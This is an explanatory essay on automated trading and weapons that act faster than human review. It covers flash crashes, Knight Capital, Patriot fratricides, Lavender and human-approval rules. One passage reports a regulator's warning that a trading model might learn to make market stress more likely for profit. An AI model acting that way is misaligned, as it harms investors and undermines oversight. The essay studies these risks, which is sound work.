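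## Financial markets, where trades finish before anyone can react

A reviewer, human or machine, can prevent an error only by deciding before the action is complete, which in financial markets may leave less than a thousandth of a second. High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Many act as market makers, offering to buy a share at, say, $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, and earning the difference. Others buy something in one market and sell it in another where the price is higher. People write the programs and set their limits but don't approve the trades. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed* (2012) describes how trading moved from exchange floors to screens, and then to programs that can send thousands of order messages a second, partly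 because human traders struggled to absorb the growing amount of market data.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall in prices. The press identified the group as Waddell & Reed. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

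Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly reconstructed what followed. Their findings appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The fund's program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same fund, made partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

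| New York time | What programs did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program started to sell | The fund's staff had chosen the program and the 9% rule |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold | Longer-term investors also bought |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell 3% | Too few investors stepped in to buy |
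| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders resold contracts to one another, and the price fell another 1.7% | Nobody had time to respond |
| 2:45:28 to 2:45:33 | The exchange's computer paused E-mini trading | Nobody had to order the pause |
| 2:45:33 to about 3:00 | E-minis recovered, while some shares kept falling | Staff at trading firms decided whether to trade, widen their prices or withdraw |
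| Evening | | Exchanges agreed which trades to cancel |

The 9% rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many investors want to buy, but on 6 May much of the trading was fast traders passing the same contracts around. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the rule, that volume alone allowed the fund's program to sell another 2,400 or so.

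Meanwhile, offers to buy E-minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. In the last half-second, the price dropped 12.75 points on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. Almost half of that drop happened in five milliseconds, as about 400 contracts sold through stop orders (standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level).

This triggered an automatic rule at CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that for five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The price began to rise when trading resumed. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single event can't show whether the price would have risen anyway. A person reads about 20 words in five seconds, so the pause mainly gave other programs time to place orders. CME Group (2010) later urged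 regulators to require similar pauses in the share markets.

Many firms' share-trading programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to judge whether the prices were real. Withdrawing was often prudent for each firm, but it left incoming sell orders without buyers. Some orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-minis had begun to recover. CME Group says some shares kept falling partly because markets were poorly coordinated, so that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them, orders went to other markets with fewer buyers.

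That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so people could still undo part of the damage. But a seller who had lost 55% got nothing back, and nobody knew the cut-off in advance. This uncertainty can drive buyers away, because a firm that buys cheaply in one market and sells in another could have one trade cancelled and be stuck with the other.

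### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed the combination of a large sale, resale among fast traders and the withdrawal of buyers. Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the fund's sale was not the cause. Waddell & Reed also denied that its selling was disruptive, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The timing gives them some support, because the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price hit bottom and sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising.

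In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American advisers to private investors mainly blamed the crash on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading", according to a slide presentation called *The Flash Crash*. The study behind the slides, also called *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), used records that show who made each E-mini trade. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash and that they traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. An earlier draft added that their selling appeared to have made the fall worse. Both findings can be true, because a trader who never holds much for long will routinely sell quickly in a falling market.

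A rival explanation is that the link between markets broke down. E-minis trade in Chicago and shares in New York, and arbitrageurs normally buy the same index wherever it is cheaper, which connects sellers in one market with buyers in the other. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, found suggestive evidence of this breakdown, which would have left a large seller in Chicago with only the buyers there. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* compares the breakdown to the weak early waves of an earthquake and argues that regulators should watch for it. Earthquake alarms give only seconds of notice, though, and if the market warning is equally short, a program would have to act on it.

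American prosecutors also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home near London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. But according to a study of the entire order book at millisecond resolution (abstract in beSpacific's *The Flash Crash*), it is highly unlikely that he caused the crash.

If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, a supervisor watching the fast traders for odd behaviour would have seen very little of it. Each program could work as its owner intended while the market as a whole failed.

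### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, even though it had much more time to react. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market.

The program ran on eight servers. A technician failed to copy an update to one of them, and nobody checked the work. The update reused an on-off setting that had once activated an old function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. When orders with the reused setting reached the server without the update, Power Peg started again, and without the counter it kept sending small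 orders.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account combined positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show each account's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

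Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to make the same error.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the program without understanding the fault, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Their hesitation is understandable, because the program handled 1% or more of all American share trading and stopping it would have let customers down, but the loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

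The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady pace, the account passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have prevented nearly the whole loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

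Knight had also received warnings. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, its computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In October 2011 another desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight repaired that desk's controls without asking whether its other programs could also send bad orders.

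Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule already required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, but Knight's failure shows that a requirement doesn't ensure that a firm builds those limits into its trading system. According to Finextra, a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with its rival Getco.

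### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader at Citigroup's London business set out to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of an index instead of the box for dollars, which created an order for $444 billion. A person had to approve the order before it went to market.

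The trader then looked at a field that should have shown the order's total value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

A window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. If each had 15 words, reading them all would have taken about 45 minutes. The trader clicked a button that overrode every warning traders were allowed to override. A final window showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, over 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The long list of warnings therefore can't fully explain why the trader went ahead. Fortune (2024) quotes the FCA's view that well-designed pop-ups enable traders to "pause, reflect, and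 appropriately review" an order, but traders have little reason to reflect when they have just seen the number they expected.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by limits that the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution program | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
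| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped more than 90% of the order by value. The execution program also spread its sales over the day, so Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The teams responsible for monitoring played no part in stopping the order. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts in six seconds. Its staff were phoning colleagues and checking news services to learn why the market was falling, and did not connect the fall with their own alerts. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team e-mailed 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours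 later.

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, about ten minutes after selling began, when a separate risk screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling took several attempts and another three and a half minutes.

A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order entirely. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk did not get one, set at $4 billion, until eleven days after the accident. Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspends trading in a share after a large price move. It raised the trigger from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the accident. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, which supervises banks' soundness, fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

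Automatic limits still depend on human judgment, but people exercise it when they set the limits and have time to think. They may then forget about the limits for years.

### Price swings within a second and a half

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues looked for smaller crashes that people could not have interrupted. They defined a crash as a price falling at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same movement upwards. Between January 2006 and February 2011 they counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American shares, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

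Shorter events were more common, and the statistical pattern changed for those lasting less than about a second. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in danger.

The count shows that such moves happen, but not that competing programs caused them, because the data contain prices and times but not the traders' identities. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examines the four most volatile months of a similar period and attributes the crashes to market rules. One type of order lets a trader sweep through the best prices on several exchanges at once. A single impatient seller can cause ten price falls in a row this way, even if a person made the decision to sell.

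The 0.8% threshold is also fairly low. On a $50 share it is 40 cents, and if the price soon recovers, only people who traded in that second lose money. Human reviewers would be too slow to help them, and may have more important problems to work on. Larger harm requires many such moves to spread or accumulate, and the count does not measure whether they do.

### Why no firm slows down alone

A trading firm that took a few extra milliseconds to check each order more carefully would lose money, as Budish, Cramton and Shim explain in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes the value of a share, a market maker's old offer stays open until the market maker cancels it, and faster rivals try to trade against it before then.

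Suppose ten firms are equally fast, and one of them, a market maker, has an outdated offer. It tries to cancel the offer while the other nine try to buy. If arrival order is random, the market maker wins one race in ten. If it adds even one millisecond of checking, it loses essentially every race. It can protect itself by charging customers more for each trade, but then it attracts fewer customers.

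Competing on speed doesn't eliminate the profit from being fastest either. Budish and his co-authors compared E-minis with a fund in New York that follows the same index. Profitable price gaps between the two typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011, but the profit per gap hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

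One proposal is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. If a market maker still offers 500 shares at $10.02 after news has raised their value to $10.10, the fastest of three rivals in a continuous market buys them and gains $40. In an auction, all three can bid before the interval ends, for example for 500 shares each at $10.09, $10.08 and $10.06.

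| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.06 | 1,500 | 500 |
| $10.08 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $10.09 | 500 | 500 |
| $10.10 | 0 | 500 |

Any price between $10.08 and $10.09 clears the market, and the exchange sets the price at the midpoint, $10.085. The highest bidder gets the shares and gains $7.50. The market maker loses $7.50 instead of $40, and would lose nothing if it cancelled before the interval ended. Being one millisecond faster helps a rival only when the news arrives just before the cut-off, which happens in about 1% of auctions lasting 100 milliseconds.

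*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured the races using the London Stock Exchange's records of both failed and successful orders. Races occurred about once a minute for each large company's shares, typically lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The paper estimated that ending them would lower the cost of trading by 17%.

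The case for batch auctions is less certain in practice. A trader who buys in an auction and needs to sell immediately elsewhere takes on extra risk, so one exchange may lose business if it switches alone. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had used auctions every few seconds, moved to continuous trading in 2020. In 2019 the American exchange ICE Futures U.S. proposed a more modest change, a delay on some orders in thinly traded contracts, to attract slower participants. National Law Review reports that a trade group for trading firms called the proposal unfair because it favoured those who post standing offers.

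Batch auctions would not restore human review either. A tenth of a second between auctions gives a program time to run more checks, but it is too short for a person to read an order. A fund that sells regardless of price could also push the price down in one auction after another.

### Limits that act without a person

After the flash crash, regulators no longer assumed that people could judge trades as they happened. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) argued that safeguards built around human judgment and speed needed to be re-evaluated. Most of the controls that now check trades simply compare a number with a limit. The table draws partly on definitions that FIA (2015), a trade body for the futures industry, gave to China's securities regulator.

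| Control | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price tolerance | How far an order's price is from a reference price | Blocks the order before it leaves the firm |
| Size and exposure limits | The value of an order, or of everything a firm holds and has on order | Blocks orders above the limit |
| Repeated-execution limit | How often a strategy trades and re-enters without human action | Stops the strategy until a person acts |
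| Price band | How far a new trade would be from recent prices | Prevents trades outside the band |
| Circuit breaker | The fall in a share or a whole market | Halts trading for a set time |
| Kill switch | A person's command or a breached limit | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones |

A limit on exposure or repeated execution would have caught Knight's error within moments. Neither would necessarily have stopped the fund's sale in 2010, which was deliberate and within the fund's means. Stopping a sale like that takes a control at the exchange, where the orders of many firms meet.

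Since 2013, American share markets have used price bands that prevent any share from falling to one cent within seconds. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes, which is long enough for people to check the news and phone one another.

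The bands caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but they couldn't do this reliably while some of those shares, or the fund itself, had stopped trading. Some funds therefore traded far below the value of their holdings.

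Halting the whole market avoids this. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip during the 2010 flash crash because the Dow Jones index fell by less than 10%, the lowest trigger at the time. Today, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020. Trading resumed each time without a similar collapse, though nobody can know whether the halts prevented one.

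China had a worse experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January trading lasted less than half an hour in total, and the authorities suspended the system the next day. A circuit breaker can speed up a fall when its triggers are this close together, because investors have reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second closes the market.

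A kill switch has a different weakness: it stops new orders but doesn't remove the positions a firm already holds. If Knight had stopped halfway, it would still have had billions of dollars of shares to sell. Some firms also use one program to offset the risks of another, so stopping only one can increase the total risk. These are reasons to decide in advance what the switch will cancel and who may use it, but they hardly justify leaving a faulty program connected for 45 minutes.

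Regulators have begun to ask whether such limits will be enough for trading programs that learn. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, in *Financial Stability in Focus*, that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also worried that firms relying on similar models would take similar positions and sell together. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance and called for stress tests of an AI-driven market shock.

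These are warnings about what could happen, and neither body presented a crash that AI had caused. Size limits and price bands apply to an order whether a person, a simple program or a learning model produced it, so they should still catch errors like Knight's. They are much less useful when many programs sell at the same time, each within its limits.

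## Warfare at machine speed

A ship's crew may have five seconds to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. An intelligence officer choosing targets for air strikes can often spend a day on one name, but not on each of 30,000. The crew would need earlier warning to judge better, while the officer would need a shorter list or more colleagues.

### Weapons that can fire by themselves

For about half a century, some weapons have been able to pick a target and fire without a person pulling the trigger, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in a 2026 paper. One is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. Another is the Patriot, a land-based system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Crews can choose how much either system does on its own.

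| System and mode | What the machine does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Finds and tracks a target and recommends firing | Presses the button to fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | Fires at anything that meets its criteria | Can order it to hold fire |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies each object on its radar | Orders each launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Launches at objects it has classified as threats | Can stop a launch |

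In automatic mode the crew is formally on the loop. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the gun's useful range, in five seconds, and one twice as fast takes two and a half. In practice, the captain makes the decision when choosing the mode, perhaps hours before anything appears on the radar.

Keeping an automatic weapon on standby and letting it fire on its own can both go wrong. In 1987 the crew of the American frigate *Stark* had left their Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down missiles automatically, on standby when an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the ship. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. In 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to decoy a missile. The gun fired at the cloud, and several rounds struck the *Missouri*.

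### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

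The British board of inquiry found several causes. The classification rules were too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification equipment sent no reply to the battery's electronic challenge, probably because of a power failure. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not get a wider picture of the air traffic from a headquarters. The army had also trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

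Accounts differ on how long the crew had. ARI, citing a 2017 report by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. The board of inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hardly anyone could have questioned the symbol on the screen in ten seconds, but with a minute the crew could have waited. The board thought that if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have looked very dangerous to people who believed a missile was coming at them.

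After the Tornado, the Army told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a launch would require a deliberate human step. On 2 April a battery's screen showed what appeared to be a ballistic missile. According to ARI, the officer directing several batteries ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare. Because of the system's mode, this order automatically started an engagement, and the missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Hawley wrote that the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure, so he took the step the Army had added without realizing that it would start an engagement.

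In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's identification equipment had worked poorly in the war, that batteries had too little information about the rest of the air battle, and that they operated in a largely automatic mode suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not come. During the 30 days the board examined, friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights and the enemy fired nine ballistic missiles. If each flight had passed one Patriot radar, and the computer had misclassified just one flight in 10,000 as a missile, the crews would have seen about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Operators who trusted the system because it classified 9,999 of every 10,000 flights correctly would then be wrong to fire on almost a third of its alarms.

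These computers followed fixed rules, and engineers could work out afterwards why they made a mistake. ARI expects more trouble from weapons that use machine learning, because their mistakes outside familiar conditions are harder to predict or explain. Its example is Project Maven, an American program that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite images. Maven's early training images came mostly from the Middle East, and it worked badly in Ukraine until the developers added images from there.

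### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Israel's army had used a system named Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

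Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, quote two of the officers in an essay on AI and military decisions. One said there were always thousands more targets waiting. The other said he spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". In Abraham's report, the officers said they made this check mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

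A person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per name, ten reviewers could approve all 37,000 names in three working days. At half an hour per name, they would need almost a year. The officers also said that a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is a man will catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone.

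The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful.

Both sides therefore agree that a computer system compiled intelligence about suspected members of armed groups, but they disagree about what the officers did with the result. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the approval records, so they don't know how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked, whether other units also approved targets in 20 seconds, or how representative the sample behind the 90% figure was. The officers' accounts are more believable because they are detailed and some incriminate the speakers,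 but six people's accounts can't show what was normal across an army.

The military partly chose this tempo. One of Abraham's sources said the number of names depended on the threshold the military set for counting someone as a militant. A stricter threshold would have produced a shorter list, with more time for each name.

### Targeting in the Iran war

American forces reportedly used similar methods on a larger scale in the war with Iran in early 2026. ARI relies mainly on press reports, including one by Tara Copp, Elizabeth Dwoskin and Ian Duncan in the *Washington Post* of 4 March. ARI says these reports indicate that the military used commercial AI, mainly Anthropic's model Claude, inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. Defence analysts said this let the military strike many targets at a pace that people alone could not have sustained.

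The evidence suggests that the software was in use, but it is little help in judging the quality of human review. The analysts spoke on a podcast published on 2 March, too early for a careful study. ARI also states that AI had sped up the search for targets, but the works it cites for this date from 2014 and 2016, so they can't be evidence about this war.

ARI also says there were documented targeting errors, and cites an 11 March letter in which senators asked the Pentagon about civilian casualties, including the bombing of a school. ARI does not show that AI caused any of these errors. People chose wrong targets long before they had AI, often because of outdated intelligence. To learn whether speed made the problem worse, an investigator would need to know how many targets each analyst approved and rejected per shift, and whether the rejection rate fell as the target lists grew.

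### Who defers to an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how people respond to AI advice in a security task. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm.

The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected how often people changed their answers.

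If this pattern holds among soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators worse at reviewing its output than no introduction at all. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed training that taught it to trust the machine. A simulator experiment with air-defence crews that varied both their training and the time available would be much more informative.

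### Flash war

A mistake by one weapon may also trigger others. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes the danger of a "flash war", named after the flash crash of 2010. Two countries' automated forces could react to each other, all while following their instructions, and turn a small incident into a battle before leaders on either side know about it.

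A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of aggression. Suppose each side automatically answers every action with one that is r times as strong, after a delay of d seconds. If people need T seconds to notice and stop the exchange, it will by then have reached

r^(T ÷ d)

times its original strength. Suppose that r is 1.2 and that people need five minutes. With a delay of one minute between actions, there are five rounds and the last action is about 2.5 times as strong as the first. With a delay of ten seconds, there are 30 rounds and the last action is 237 times as strong, unless one side runs out of weapons. If r is 0.8, the exchange dies out, and it dies out sooner when the machines are faster. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the rules for responding are escalatory, and generals can set those rules in advance.

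Militaries can't set the rules that an enemy's machines follow, and may not know them. This is the closest parallel with markets, where firms also hide their programs from rivals and find out how the programs interact only when they trade against each other. The problem is worse for militaries, because trading programs interact every day, while two armies may have no experience of each other's machines before a crisis.

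Exchanges can also halt all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards, whereas no one can halt two armies from outside or reverse a sinking. On the other hand, ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to reach each other, so most physical fighting can't spread in milliseconds. Political leaders also usually decide whether to retaliate for an incident. The analogy with markets is strongest for attacks on computer networks and for forces already within range of one another.

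There is no known case of a flash war. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. That makes the mechanism more plausible, but one game is not enough to estimate how likely it is.

### Petrov's false alarm

People who defend slow human judgment often cite Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

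Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and had faults. The ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so he had minutes to think, and there was time for another kind of sensor to confirm or contradict the warning.

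The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute at most, lacked the full picture of the air traffic, and had learned to trust their computer. If every previous alert from Petrov's satellites had been correct, he might well have trusted them too.

Petrov's case shows that a person can correct a machine by using knowledge it lacks, but not how often this happens. Petrov later said that he had not been sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on as real. Even then, nuclear war would not necessarily have followed, because the decision to launch was up to his superiors. We also hear about Petrov because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real attack would have used much the same reasoning, so to judge the value of human delay, we would also need to know how often people overrule correct warnings.

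### Is the human step a handicap?

Hill and Gerras think that keeping a person involved in every decision will fail in an intense war between advanced armies. More sensors, unmanned weapons and links between them will produce more decisions that have to be made faster. People will become the bottleneck, and each delay will make the decisions waiting behind it more out of date. War Room (2024), an online journal of the Army War College, highlights this line from a follow-up podcast with Hill and Gerras: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose."

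They also predict how officers will cope with a backlog they can't clear. Some will bundle many small recommendations into one approval and no longer know what they are approving. Others will accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission, for example to show them less information or to let it handle more cases alone. Each workaround eases the backlog and still lets the army say that a person is in control. The programmers who silently approved AI-written code did something similar, with much less at stake.

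This account of how review becomes a formality is convincing, but the only evidence from war that Hill and Gerras offer is the pair of quotations about Lavender. They conclude that machines that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They also suggest that an AI designed to limit harm to people might choose more compassionately than an officer using an AI that only gives advice. In support, they cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected the applicants. The same could happen with names on a target list, but the experiment did not test military targeting.

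Whether requiring human approval loses battles depends on how much delay it adds. ARI quotes Scharre's 2016 argument that a person could often authorise each target with little delay, because modern missiles already steer themselves after launch. If a missile takes four minutes to arrive, a ten-second approval adds about 4% to that time, but a defender facing a missile five seconds away has no time for one.

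In Ukraine, the need for human crews limits how many drones can fly more than it limits how fast each decision is made. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that one drone strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. To fly ten times as many drones, an army would need ten times as many crews, unless software took over some of the work. Jamming adds to the pressure to automate, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot usually fails. ARI accepts that jamming is the best reason for letting weapons act alone, but notes that it also leaves nobody able to call them back. According to CSIS, no country has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job by itself, though Russia has come closest.

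Others at the Army War College disagree with Hill and Gerras. In the War Room podcast *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf draw on many wargames to argue that machines may rush commanders into decisions that work tactically but are disastrous strategically. A faster strike can win an engagement and still start a war the government didn't want. So the case for speed is much stronger for shooting down a missile than for choosing whom to attack first.

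### Control in the design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that people should exercise control mainly before the fighting starts. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van. A soldier who sees a white van has only weak clues, such as how it moves, to judge whether it carries explosives. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can learn them. If the situation is too new for the model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide probably won't do better.

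Someone must also decide how many harmless vans to risk hitting for each dangerous one stopped. The signal detection model from the vigilance research can illustrate this choice with an example of 1,000 vans, ten of them dangerous, and a system that separates the two kinds fairly well (d′ of 2).

| Criterion (c) | Dangerous vans hit | Dangerous vans missed | Harmless vans hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 157 |
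| 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 66 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

No setting avoids both kinds of error, and even at the strictest one the system hits twice as many harmless vans as dangerous ones. Santoro thinks the choice of setting belongs to people who can debate it beforehand and answer for it, not to whoever is on duty. He would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of attacks. Designers, buyers and commanders would share responsibility, and the law would treat an honest mistake differently from negligence, as it already does for soldiers.

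The argument works well when the operator has the same information as the machine, because a second look then mostly shifts the decision threshold, and a frightened operator may shift it the wrong way. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

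A reviewer may get new information by phoning another unit, waiting for a second sensor or asking someone who knows the neighbourhood. This makes it easier to tell dangerous vans from harmless ones, which can reduce both mistaken attacks and missed threats. Petrov's other sensors gave him this kind of information. Human review is worth the delay if the reviewer can use the time to learn something that isn't in the machine's data.

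Control by design also depends on what the designers want. If Abraham's sources are right, senior officers had decided in advance how certain Lavender's identifications had to be and how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike. The system may have applied their policy consistently. Operators watching for systemic failure also need to find out which strikes were wrong, and in a war that may take months.

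### Five seconds by law

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI presents five seconds as the least time that could be useful. The number comes mainly from research on attention, including a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars can take in the traffic around them. ARI concludes that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It says that operators also need training and displays that show why the machine recommends a target.
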